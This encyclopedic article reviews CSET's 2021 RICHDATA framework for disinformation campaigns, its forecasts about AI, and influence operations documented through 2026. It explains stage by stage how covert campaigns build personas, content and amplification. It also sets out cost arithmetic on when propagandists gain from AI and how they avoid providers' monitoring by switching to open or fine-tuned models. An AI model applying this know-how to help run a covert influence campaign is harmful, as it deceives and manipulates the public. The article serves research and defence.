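# CSET's "AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns" (2021): Framework, Forecasts and Record

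## The two reports and the RICHDATA stages of a campaign

*AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* is a two-part policy study of how covert political manipulation works online and how machine learning might change it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, published both parts in December 2021. Part 1, *The RICHDATA Framework*, breaks a disinformation campaign into stages. Part 2, *A Threat Model*, examines what AI could do at those stages for the people running the campaign. According to OODA Loop's *CSET Releases Part II of Series* (2021), a notice on a security-analysis site, Part 1 came out early that month and Part 2 no later than the 20th.

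Katerina Sedova, then a research fellow in CSET's CyberAI Project, was the lead author. C. McNeill, A. Johnson, A. Joshi and I. Wulkan wrote Part 1 with her. According to CSET's *More than Deepfakes*, Sedova led engineering teams at Microsoft, some of them working on browser security, then published research on disinformation and advised NATO's strategic communications centre, and later drafted legislation for a Senate committee. Her career helps explain why the reports apply a tool from computer security to propaganda and are written for policymakers.

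CSET defines disinformation campaigns as "influence operations that involve covert efforts to intentionally spread false or misleading information". Influence operations are a wider category that includes any covert or deceptive effort to change what an audience believes or does. CSET's definition of disinformation campaigns excludes a government's open propaganda, which is not covert, and rumours that people pass on in good faith. Operations that spread true material under a false name are harder to classify. A genuine stolen email leaked by an invented persona, for example, deceives readers only about where it came from, so "misleading" must be read broadly to cover it.

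### From one text generator to a whole campaign

The series had a forerunner in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, 2021), which Sedova and three colleagues published in May 2021. It tested GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI had unveiled the year before and had not yet opened to the public, on six writing tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The researchers worked with the model as what they called a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt, the model drafts, and the person selects and edits.

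GPT-3 needed little help to produce varied short messages on a theme such as climate change denial. It wrote medium-length stories from a headline, and with extra training it did so consistently. In a small-scale test, it rewrote news articles with a new slant reasonably well. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but nobody could tell how potential followers would react. The team needed only minutes to produce messages aimed at members of particular racial or religious groups, and the model used stereotypes and racist language in them. In the best-remembered test, on persuasion, survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. According to CSET, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. That is a striking figure, but it doesn't show that the new opinion would last or hold up after people read opposing messages.

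Buchanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would not replace everyone in a disinformation operation but would let the remaining people produce far more. Buchanan told Axios, in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), that much of the value lay in trying many versions of a message and keeping whatever worked. He and his colleagues advised defenders to focus on the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread the text rather than on who wrote it, because machine-written text blended in too well. That advice leads to Part 1, since defenders who cannot easily catch a campaign by its text need a description of its other parts.

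Part 1 compares a disinformation campaign to a digital marketing campaign with malicious intent. Operators rely on the same platform features as advertisers, such as audience data, sponsored posts and event pages. Part 2 argues that machine learning can strengthen techniques throughout a campaign. CSET's *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* calls a future of AI-powered campaigns "likely inevitable" but adds that it might not be very disruptive if societies act now.

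Seven months earlier, Sedova and her co-authors on the GPT-3 study had described a flood of automated propaganda as plausible but expressly not inevitable. By December the CSET team was more confident, and held that campaigns were already using AI. The two claims differ slightly, since a campaign can use AI without producing a flood of propaganda. The hopeful half of the forecast is also hard to test. If AI-powered campaigns turn out to do little damage, societies may have acted in time, or the danger may have been smaller than CSET thought.

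### The stages, with one operation followed through them

RICHDATA is a kill chain, a type of model that security analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin popularised for attacks on computer networks. *The potential of Cyber Threat Intelligence analytical frameworks* (Baraniuk and Marszałek, 2024) describes the seven consecutive stages of Lockheed Martin's version: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker must complete every stage, so a defender needs to block only one, preferably as early as possible.

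CSET's version also has seven stages: reconnaissance, infrastructure, content creation and hijacking, deployment, amplification, trolling, and actualization. The name has eight letters because the third stage supplies both the C and the H. Short summaries tend to omit this. The Information Professionals Association's *CSET Study Unveils “RICHDATA” Disinformation Kill Chain*, for example, lists the third stage as "content" and the sixth as "sustained engagement", so its list doesn't spell the acronym. It also describes the framework as a pyramid.

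An operation from May 2016 illustrates the stages. The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online, organised two opposing protests on the same Houston street at the same hour. Senate investigators later published the details.

In the first stage, reconnaissance, operators watch a society and study the audience they hope to manipulate to learn which groups exist and what divides them. This requires access to people's public conversations and enough cultural knowledge to understand them. The Houston protest exploited divisions over Islam in Texas. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency*, the Senate Intelligence Committee saw in the protest a command of American politics and a readiness to exploit the country's most divisive issues.

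Operators use that picture to decide whom to impersonate. In RICHDATA, infrastructure means believable personas, social media accounts, and groups that people might want to join, rather than the servers and domains it means in computer security. The Agency had a Facebook page for each side of the quarrel. Heart of Texas promoted Texan secession and, as The Texas Tribune (2017) reported, played on an image of guns and barbecue until it had hundreds of thousands of followers. United Muslims of America had more than 328,000, according to PolitiFact. Followings of that size take time to build. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) summarises research by Linvill and Warren, who sorted the Agency's accounts into five functional types and traced them through phases of introduction, growth and amplification. An account in the growth phase has to post constantly to attract followers, so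 in practice operators build the infrastructure and produce the content at the same time.

CSET describes the content as a constant flow of posts, long articles, photos, memes and videos. Operators need writers and designers, or a machine that does part of their work. Nearly all of the six jobs in the GPT-3 study belong to this stage. Much of the Agency's material was not false in any checkable sense. A joke about barbecue, for example, gives a page a character that makes a later, pointed message believable. In hijacking, the other half of the stage, operators take over material or conversations that other people have started, which takes fewer resources than creating their own. On the night of the September 2016 presidential debate, for instance, the Agency's accounts posted under the hashtags that ordinary viewers were using.

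In the deployment stage, operators choose a channel and a time and release the material. For Houston the Agency used Facebook events and paid advertisements, much as an advertiser promoting a local event would have done. Heart of Texas announced a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" at noon on 21 May, outside the Islamic Da'wah Center. United Muslims of America called its followers to the same place at the same time, to "Save Islamic Knowledge". Nearly 15,000 people saw the advertisements, according to PolitiFact.

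Operators then need their material to reach people beyond their own followers. CSET names three means of amplification: bots, the platforms' ranking algorithms, and social engineering, which here means tricking real people into passing the material on. Cho and Yoon looked at 1,063 posts from the Agency's Twitter accounts on that debate night and found that 40% were retweets. When they grouped posts by meaning, nearly every group consisted of identical text. Fifteen accounts had posted the same joke about wearing a hazmat suit to a public library. Amplification this crude can be detected with a simple text comparison. Cho and Yoon read Sedova and colleagues as putting bot networks at the centre of the process. That reading is a little narrow, because CSET also lists algorithms and unwitting humans, which don't leave rows of duplicate posts.

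Trolling in RICHDATA covers all sustained engagement with real users, not just the baiting of strangers that the word usually means. CSET calls it the disinformation equivalent of "hand-to-hand combat". Operators argue, flatter, provoke and reply. This is probably the most labour-intensive stage, because operators have to respond to what each user wrote and keep a persona in character from one exchange to the next. The Russian effort of 2016 relied on hundreds of people. The stage produces users who feel that they know the persona and may do what it asks.

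Actualization is the stage when a campaign achieves its aim and its targets change their minds or act. In Houston, followers of both pages turned up on Travis Street, unaware that the same office in St Petersburg had invited both groups. The Texas Tribune describes what looked like an ordinary protest and counter-protest until it escalated into confrontation and verbal attacks.

KUT (2019), a Texas public radio station, described small crowds, with a handful of people behind a "White Lives Matter" banner. Nearly 15,000 people had seen the advertisements and hundreds of thousands followed the pages, so the turnout was poor by a marketer's standards. The special counsel Robert Mueller's report, which KUT quotes, found that some of the Agency's other rallies drew few participants or none and others drew hundreds. Whether a few dozen people shouting at each other counts as success depends on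 what the operators wanted. A photograph of Americans confronting each other may have been enough. Mueller also found that the Agency closely monitored how its rallies did, so the last stage of a campaign informs the first and the stages form something close to a loop.

CSET also warns that a campaign that gains a genuine following can become endemic to a society and impossible to tell apart from the society's own debate.

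### RICHDATA among other kill chains

Others had adapted the kill chain to propaganda before CSET did. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, list several of these earlier attempts and sort them by audience and level of detail. Clint Watts, a former FBI agent who studies influence operations, wrote his version for social media platforms that want to detect them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, wrote for platforms, intelligence agencies, the media and teachers, and described the attacker's broad strategy, with steps such as finding the divisions in a society. AMITT, developed by a volunteer group at the Credibility Coalition, by contrast catalogued specific actions such as creating fake profiles.

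AMITT's successor, DISARM, is much more detailed than RICHDATA. It grew out of a 2022 merger of earlier frameworks, and *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) counts sixteen tactics and more than a hundred techniques in it. RICHDATA has a single "deployment" stage, whereas DISARM's "deliver content" tactic has separate entries for running advertisements, posting, commenting and attracting the traditional press. Each entry has a code. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) applies these codes to a Russian campaign which claimed that Ukraine had resold French howitzers, using one for bogus expert claims and another for one-way posting on Telegram. Analysts in different countries can compare such records by computer, which RICHDATA's seven headings alone would not allow. A legislator could learn those headings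 much faster than DISARM, however.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, group RICHDATA with DISARM as frameworks that split operations into tactics and techniques. The two differ somewhat in purpose. Both name activities, but RICHDATA does so at a level of generality closer to Schneier's.

Nimmo and Hutchins later proposed their own model, the Online Operations Kill Chain, and their reasons for it are also criticisms of kill chains in general. Both worked at Meta, whose investigators remove the networks behind such campaigns, and Hutchins had co-written the original Lockheed Martin paper. One of their objections is that most kill chains begin with reconnaissance, even though an operator who wants to study people on social media will usually first need an internet connection, an email address or phone number, and an account, and will probably have disguised that account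 as well. Their ten-link chain therefore begins with acquiring assets and disguising them. Investigators who detect an operation at these early steps can stop it before it publishes anything. In Nimmo and Hutchins's hypothetical example, a network registers its accounts through one obscure email provider and gives them computer-generated faces. A platform that learns to spot the combination could catch the next batch before it posts.

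The objection applies to RICHDATA, which puts reconnaissance first and accounts second, but its force is limited. Part 1 uses the phrase "stages or building blocks", and the infrastructure stage does cover accounts, though late. Loth and colleagues argue more generally that the stages of a disinformation campaign overlap, repeat and run in parallel, so a kill chain works better as a guide to where defenders can intervene than as a timetable. If so, the order matters little. But a policymaker who takes it literally might conclude that the earliest opportunity to intervene lies in protecting user data from snooping, when it may lie in the trade in fake accounts.

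They also complain that each model covers one kind of threat, while real operations mix them. In 2016 Russian military intelligence hacked email accounts, ran social media personas, placed articles in mainstream outlets and leaked stolen documents through a third party. A disinformation model and a hacking model would each cover only part of this. The criticism applies to RICHDATA, which by definition covers only disinformation. A defender could answer that the narrow scope serves a purpose. Congress does not legislate on "online operations" in general, and a model that also has to describe romance scams and terrorist recruitment will explain little about polarisation or the limits of free speech, which CSET counts among the problems that make disinformation hard to fight.

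The most serious objection is about evidence. Nimmo and Hutchins restrict their model to behaviour that investigators can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence, and they exclude an operation's strategic goal because outsiders can only guess at it. Analysts who apply RICHDATA's last stage, actualization, will often have to guess too, because it covers changes in belief as well as visible action. Reporters could count the people who came to Travis Street, but no one knows how many followers of Heart of Texas came to think worse of Muslims because of the page, or how many followed it because they already held that view.

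The framework still has good reason to include a final stage. Policymakers care about disinformation because of what it does to people, and a model that stops at observable behaviour cannot distinguish an operation that influences many people from one that nobody reads. Nimmo and Hutchins themselves mention Spamouflage, a Chinese network whose posts typically drew no reaction from anyone outside it. They also do not exclude intent entirely, since they define an online operation by its "apparent intent of causing harm". However, including a final stage does not justify an analyst in assuming that an operation reached it.

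Nimmo and Hutchins's model shares a further difficulty with CSET's. Breaking one link of the original kill chain would stop an attack because an intruder needed every link, but propagandists can do without some of them. Nimmo and Hutchins concede that not every operator goes through every phase, and Loth and colleagues note that a campaign can deceive people whom nobody studied beforehand. Breaking a link that the operator can skip achieves little. And if CSET is right that a successful campaign can become part of a society's own debate, then at some point removing every fake account will leave the belief in place, because real people will carry it on.

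Baraniuk and Marszałek compared security-style models with older methods from communication studies. They found that the security-style models had limited methodological benefits, and judged them most useful for the parts of an operation that run through cyberspace. Loth and colleagues argue that existing kill chains describe what operators do but hardly cover what happens in the people they target. They tried to fill this gap with an experiment in which 504 participants judged whether news fragments were real or fake and whether a human or a machine had written them. Accuracy at judging fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten fragments to 60.9% by the third ten. They call this trend exploratory because they did not correct for differences between participants or for people dropping out.

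## What Part 2 expected AI to change

In Part 2, Sedova and her colleagues ask how far machine learning could speed up or take over the human work that Part 1 describes. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following a programmer's rules. News feed ranking and text generators such as GPT-3 both use it.

CSET describes the use of AI in disinformation campaigns as "already underway" and says that tools for synthetic text and deepfakes can already produce viral disinformation at scale. It is less certain about bots that behave like people and troll with tailored messages, which it says "may soon" follow. However, for text and video, most of the evidence in 2021 showed what the tools could do, not that propagandists were using them.

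### The forecast, stage by stage

In reconnaissance, machine learning shortens the work of studying an audience by finding patterns in what people click and share that a human would miss. An operator could then target individuals instead of broad groups such as Texans or Muslims. This targeting depends on user data, and CSET wants platforms and Congress to keep that data away from such operators and their proxies. An operator who learns that two habits go together still has to work out what to say to the people who have both.

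In 2021 the main source of synthetic faces for fake personas was the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. An essay that CSET reposted in 2022 from the website Just Security explains that one network, the discriminator, learns from real examples to judge whether a new image is real, while the other, the generator, produces images meant to fool it. The generator improves with training until it produces convincing portraits of people who don't exist. Operators can use these portraits instead of stealing photographs that someone might recognise. According to the essay, Russia had already used such faces on swarms of fake accounts, so this part of the forecast described existing practice. But a portrait is a small part of a persona. Heart of Texas won its followers with posts about guns and barbecue, which required someone who knew what Texans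 would find funny.

CSET's case was strongest for the content stage, because Sedova and three colleagues had tested GPT-3 themselves. Their study, as quoted by Axios, described a future campaign in which senior managers give orders to a machine "instead of overseeing teams of human content creators". But they judged that no autonomous system of the time could replace the entire Internet Research Agency.

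Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with machine learning, had a weaker record. Politically motivated deepfakes were largely absent from the 2020 US presidential election, according to CSET's 2022 essay. Simple editing software and misleading captions on existing material were far more common. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Kremlin reportedly planned to fake a Ukrainian attack with actors and corpses. A forgery doesn't have to look real to spread, which may explain why well-funded operators didn't rush to spend money on realism. Synthetic media did most of its damage in private life, above all to women and marginalised communities. The existence of deepfakes can also help a person caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as an AI forgery, an advantage the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend".

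At the deployment and amplification stages, CSET expected AI to add speed, volume and reach, along with more precise tailoring. Much of the AI involved belongs to the platforms. Their recommendation systems learn what holds each user's attention, so an operator with sufficiently provocative material benefits without owning a model. Operators themselves contribute bots, automated accounts that machine learning can make harder to tell from people. Bot-detection services publish data for training detectors, but according to the 2022 essay, bot-makers can train on the same data. Nobody knew how far this had gone. Twitter's $44 billion sale ran into a dispute over how many of its accounts were bots, and even that did not settle the number.

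CSET used the words "may soon" in its forecast for the trolling stage. A conversational bot, a language model built to hold an open-ended exchange, could provoke or flatter many people at once. CSET still expected people to be involved, with the technology "paired with human operators". The 2022 essay goes further and predicts that fully autonomous accounts will soon appear in large numbers. It also describes a halfway stage in which software spots a trending topic, people curate a pool of messages, and chatbots deliver a personalised version to each target. This shows how existing parts could fit together, but it is not evidence that anyone had assembled them.

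The difference between the two forecasts matters because trolling takes so much labour. The number of conversations still depends on the number of staff if a person has to approve every reply, but otherwise it depends on how many accounts survive detection.

CSET names no technique for actualization in its summary of findings. AI could change more minds only indirectly, through better targeting or longer conversations at the earlier stages, and the forecast does not quantify this effect.

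### Trends that CSET thought would make it worse

CSET lists three social and commercial trends that could worsen these risks. Part 1 has a fourth, which is that advertisers and propagandists use the same platform features. OODA Loop also includes this trend in its summary of Part 2.

One trend is the blurring of foreign and domestic operations. In the Houston case, investigators could distinguish the office in St Petersburg from the Texans who turned up. That becomes harder when domestic groups copy foreign methods, as they were doing according to the 2022 essay. Language models would also remove some of the clues that used to expose foreigners. Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) lists stilted phrasing, idioms translated word for word, and blocks of copied text. A model seldom produces these, though Musser thinks it may still fail to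 match the way a small community talks.

Another is influence as a service, in which private firms run operations for paying clients. CSET expected these firms to adopt text and image generators as the tools spread, which would increase the amount of machine-made political talk. Musser cites research on public contracts which found that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. A firm that competes on price has a strong reason to automate, which a government propaganda office may lack. Musser speculates that an office might even resist automation if its rewards depend on the size of its staff.

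The last trend is the conflict over where harmful disinformation ends and protected speech begins. AI complicates this by adding the question of whether a machine made a post, which is easy to confuse with whether the post is harmful or protected. Software can help to identify machine-made posts, but this does not establish whether they are false or lawful. Judging whether a post is false or misleading is much harder to automate because, as the 2022 essay notes, the answer can depend on humour, history or insinuation. Automated filters already block some accurate and lawful material by mistake, and a larger volume of fluent synthetic text would increase the number of borderline cases they could misjudge.

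### Does automation save propagandists money?

The forecast assumes that machines would do this work more cheaply than people, and experts disagreed about that. At a 2020 workshop that Musser quotes, some participants thought human labour might remain the better bargain. Musser, who also worked at CSET, built a model to find out. It covers short social media posts, and in its main version a person checks each output before posting it:

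**cost per usable post = (cost of generating one output + cost of reviewing it) ÷ share of outputs that are usable**

The division accounts for unusable outputs. If only half are usable, the operator pays for two to get one. The human-machine team is worthwhile when the result is lower than the cost of having a person write a post from scratch.

Musser took ranges for wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and workloads (5 to 25 posts an hour) from job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, a later Russian outfit with apparent links to it. No one had measured how much faster a propagandist can review a post than write one, so Musser borrowed a range of two to ten times from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code. Running the model costs about 0.06 to 2.4 cents per output.

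At the midpoints of these ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts, so each post costs about 36 cents. A reviewer works six times as fast and gets through 90 outputs an hour, at about 6 cents each. Adding 1 cent for the model gives 7 cents per output. If three-quarters of the outputs are usable, a usable post costs a little over 9 cents. The same arithmetic for other levels of reliability gives these figures:

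| Share of outputs usable | Cost per usable post | Difference from hand-written posts, over 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 cents | $3.4 million more |
| 25% | 28 cents | $0.8 million less |
| 50% | 14 cents | $2.2 million less |
| 75% | 9 cents | $2.7 million less |
| 100% | 7 cents | $2.9 million less |

With these inputs, the two methods cost the same when about 19% of outputs are usable. Musser's estimate is 25%, because he drew 10,000 combinations from across the ranges instead of using the midpoints, and in some of them the reviewer is only about twice as fast as the writer. The 95% interval runs from 12% to 51%, and nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about reviewing speed. For a model with 75% usable outputs, Musser estimates an average saving of about $3 million over 10 million posts, or more than two-thirds of the cost of writing them, with a 95% interval from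 $430,000 to $9.4 million.

GPT-3 probably cleared the 25% break-even point already. In an experiment that Musser cites, researchers used it to write 18 articles making the same claims as known propaganda, and they judged only two irrelevant to the intended thesis. Musser admits that relevance is a low standard, but the break-even rate is also low.

So the economic premise holds for writing posts, but writing is only one of the jobs in a campaign, and the premise supports much less than all of Part 2. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. A saving of $3 million over 10 million posts would also matter more to a small firm than to a government. Twitter's incomplete published data suggest that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had passed 10 million covert posts on Twitter between late 2018 and the end of 2021.

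Musser also asked whether AI companies could make misuse expensive. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor what customers generate and close a propagandist's account. Musser estimated that opening a new account takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, costing $6.84 on average. A propagandist whose only alternative is writing by hand would give up a model that is 75% reliable only if the company had roughly a 4% or higher chance of detecting misuse with each output. Monitoring has little effect if that chance is below 0.1%.

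The calculation changes once propagandists can download an open model and run it where no company can monitor it. As the table shows, they get most of the saving once half the outputs are usable, so a somewhat worse model is nearly as good. If an open model performs 90% as well as the monitored one, and both produce usable outputs more than half the time, operators will switch once the chance of detection reaches about 0.2% per output. Monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. Elsewhere Musser gives a maximum of $740,000 for an open model with 70% usable outputs. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since the second is higher but seems to involve a smaller gap between the models. Under either figure, the propagandist keeps most of the saving.

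A propagandist could also spend $600 on fine-tuning an existing open model, which means training it a little further for a particular job. If that made 85% of its outputs usable, the tuned model would cost less than an equally good monitored model with a 0.1% detection rate in any campaign longer than about 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost, would pay off only beyond about 410 million posts. Musser concludes that even states have little economic reason to build propaganda models in secret.

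Propagandists may not try to minimise costs. Analysts predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes, but few appeared for years after the technology became available. AI-generated images became common in disinformation only when text-to-image tools made them easy to produce. Musser suspects that ease of use affects propagandists' choices more than capability does, and that some would choose a convenient chatbot, even a monitored one, over a cheaper open model they had to set up themselves.

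Later work has weakened the assumption that a person must check each post. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examines small models that operators can run on their own equipment, which suits covert work because an outside provider might discover the operation or cut it off. It concludes that fully automated production of influence content is within reach and already a risk. In 2026, NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* found that systems of several AI agents can run whole campaigns with minimal human oversight. In Musser's formula, the only cost without a reviewer is running the model, which is about 1 cent per output, compared with an average of 44 cents for a hand-written post.

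### Actors, behaviour and content

Sedova and Musser co-wrote a broader threat analysis, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, January 2023). It was a collaboration between CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms. The project drew on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021, two months before CSET published RICHDATA, so it developed alongside Part 2 as much as after it. The paper covers only text, partly because researchers had studied text less than deepfakes, and partly because machine-written text is particularly hard to recognise.

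Goldstein and colleagues used a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François that covers who runs an operation (the actors), how they run it and what they publish. Under actors, they expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists of more kinds and to give an advantage to hired firms that automate. That prediction has no obvious place in a kill chain, which follows a campaign through its stages and starts with an operator who has already decided to run one.

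Under behaviour, they expected campaigns to grow and expensive tactics, such as testing messages across several platforms, to become cheaper. New tactics might also appear, such as chatbots that write to individuals in real time, much like the trolling bots of Part 2. Under content, they expected better messages from propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture. They also expected campaigns to become harder to find, since a model can word the same point differently each time, as it could have done with the Agency's fifteen identical jokes about a hazmat suit.

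Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but they said it was unclear exactly how the models would be used and named five unknowns. One was which new abilities would emerge as a side effect of well-meant research, since a general model could become good at long persuasive arguments without anyone intending it. Another was whether propagandists would do better with models built or adapted for the purpose than with general ones. On this second question, Musser's figures favour cheap adaptation over building a model from scratch, but they cover only cost.

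They also did not know how much various actors would invest in language models. Heavy investment by anyone would raise the chance that propagandists get hold of one, legitimately or by theft. Another unknown was whether governments or industries would develop norms against using models for propaganda. The fifth was when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public, including propagandists without technical skills. OpenAI had largely settled that question by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, before the report came out.

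## The forecasts against operations found since 2022

Most public knowledge of AI in influence operations comes from the companies that sell the models, social media platforms, and research firms such as Graphika, which maps networks of accounts. Several of them rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. A Category One operation stays within a single community on one platform. A Category Three operation is active on several platforms, and real people have started to spread its material. In Category Four, the mainstream media carry the material, and in Category Five, prominent people amplify it. A Category Six operation leads to a policy response or includes a call for violence. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it, so even a high rating does not show that an operation reached actualization.

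### From reconnaissance to trolling

The most ambitious account of AI-driven reconnaissance is in documents that leaked in 2025 from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for Graphika, that GoLaxy claims its systems use AI to collect data, profile users and tailor messages to them. This closely matches CSET's forecast, but GoLaxy was describing its own product, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign by November 2025. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, is more inclined to believe that Chinese operators can already do this with domestic tools, and considers Russia well behind.

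A cruder version has been in use in Malaysia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform, linked to an Istanbul technology company, whose operators used the chatbot Claude to build a voter-targeting system. The system combined census data with millions of voter records to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The forecast for reconnaissance is therefore partly correct. AI has made audience research cheaper, but the published cases don't yet include the mass targeting of individuals that GoLaxy advertised.

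The forecast about infrastructure has held up well. Meliorator, the software behind a Russian bot farm that the US Justice Department disrupted in 2024, ran roughly 1,000 fake profiles on X. The Malaysian platform managed about as many, and made each account behave like an ordinary user's for a while before putting it to use. Its customers could set how many artificial views a politician's account received, and one asked for a million. Another firm in Anthropic's report, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. Many of the commenting accounts had AI-generated faces, as CSET expected.

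The evidence on content is better, because one propaganda site's articles are available from before and after it adopted a language model. DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT almost word for word until September 2023. On 20 September its operators switched to using a model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The switch is easy to date because one story published that day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

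Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. They used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had slumped in the two months before the switch and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. Their measure of topic diversity also rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they call it almost double. Notes that the model left in some articles show that the operators also had it score source stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time.

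They then tested whether quality had suffered. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten that the site had published before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So the operators more than doubled their output with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. This is a respectable result, since the older articles were stolen from professional partisan writers. But twenty articles on one subject are a small sample, and the respondents were paid to read text that they might otherwise have scrolled past.

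Other operations have also grown. CopyCop, a Russian-linked network that uses similar methods, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. The security company Recorded Future found that the network had switched to open models running on its own machines. Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that impersonates journalists and officials. Researchers at Check First and Reset Tech counted 587 pieces of its content in the eight months to May 2025, up from 230 in an earlier one-year period. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different readers.

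The operations found since 2022 bear out CSET's forecast about scale, but they show less evidence of better quality. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark, and concluded that researchers' expectations of more convincing propaganda had been "largely overstated".

Deployment and amplification have become faster but not much better targeted. On 11 September 2025 the agency's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which helped expose them.

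The weakness is clearest in the trolling stage. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes more than 500 Telegram accounts that posed as ordinary people and probably used language models to write pro-Russian replies in several languages. In December 2024 a channel about migration posted a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den. Within minutes the accounts posted 28 indignant comments about American priorities, some of which mentioned Ukraine. The accounts also left 45 comments about immigration and the Israel-Hamas war under a skincare advertisement. Real users complained about bots, and administrators deleted posts and banned accounts.

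CSET had expected bots, paired with human operators, to troll people with "precisely tailored messages". This network used bots, but apparently nobody checked whether their replies made sense. Some operators have come closer. In a case Anthropic found, operators cloned a real activist's account and used it for live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The trolling forecast is only partly borne out so far, because automated replies are common but sustained, convincing conversation is rare in the published cases.

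### The International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI). The institute called itself an expert community, gave a street address in Israel, and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Its website, which dated from February 2025, published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia over Western countries.

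OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) separates the operators' use of ChatGPT from the rest of their work. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told the model to hide any linguistic sign of it. They mostly asked for short posts promoting IBI articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also generated replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow IBI. One operator produced German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

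ChatGPT contributed little to the institute itself. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site had published under experts' names and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. A paper by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. A Slavic speaker seems to have produced other texts with machine translation. An article on Germany, for example, called the "Ampel" (traffic light) coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. OpenAI reports that its models did not generate the site's articles, but it cannot rule out other companies' models, and machine translation is also a kind of AI.

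Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, adds that the site listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of it, and that UNICEF denied being a partner. Meta, which removed related accounts after a tip from OpenAI, found that the operators had also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. A few real people in Israel may have represented IBI at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

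Typical posts drew few views. The Telegram channels did better, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though Heart of Texas had hundreds of thousands in 2016 without this technology. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. In RICHDATA's terms, AI helped most with amplification and replies, while people relied largely on theft for the hardest part, which was putting together a credible institution.

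### Reach and real effects

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered five campaigns. None had meaningfully increased its audience by using OpenAI's models, and none rated above Category Two. Eighteen months later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy similarly found that a wider set of operations produced content quickly and in large amounts but had little organic reach. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, collected 120 million views, but that figure may overstate its real audience, since some of its videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

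Much of 2026 fits that pattern. In June OpenAI found no meaningful breakout from China-linked campaigns against American data centres and tariffs. It rated the campaigns at One and Two, according to CyberScoop. Most of the content from the nine operations in Anthropic's September report drew little or no authentic engagement. The exceptions had state media backing. In one, which Anthropic rated at Four, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material that a radio station broadcast daily on FM.

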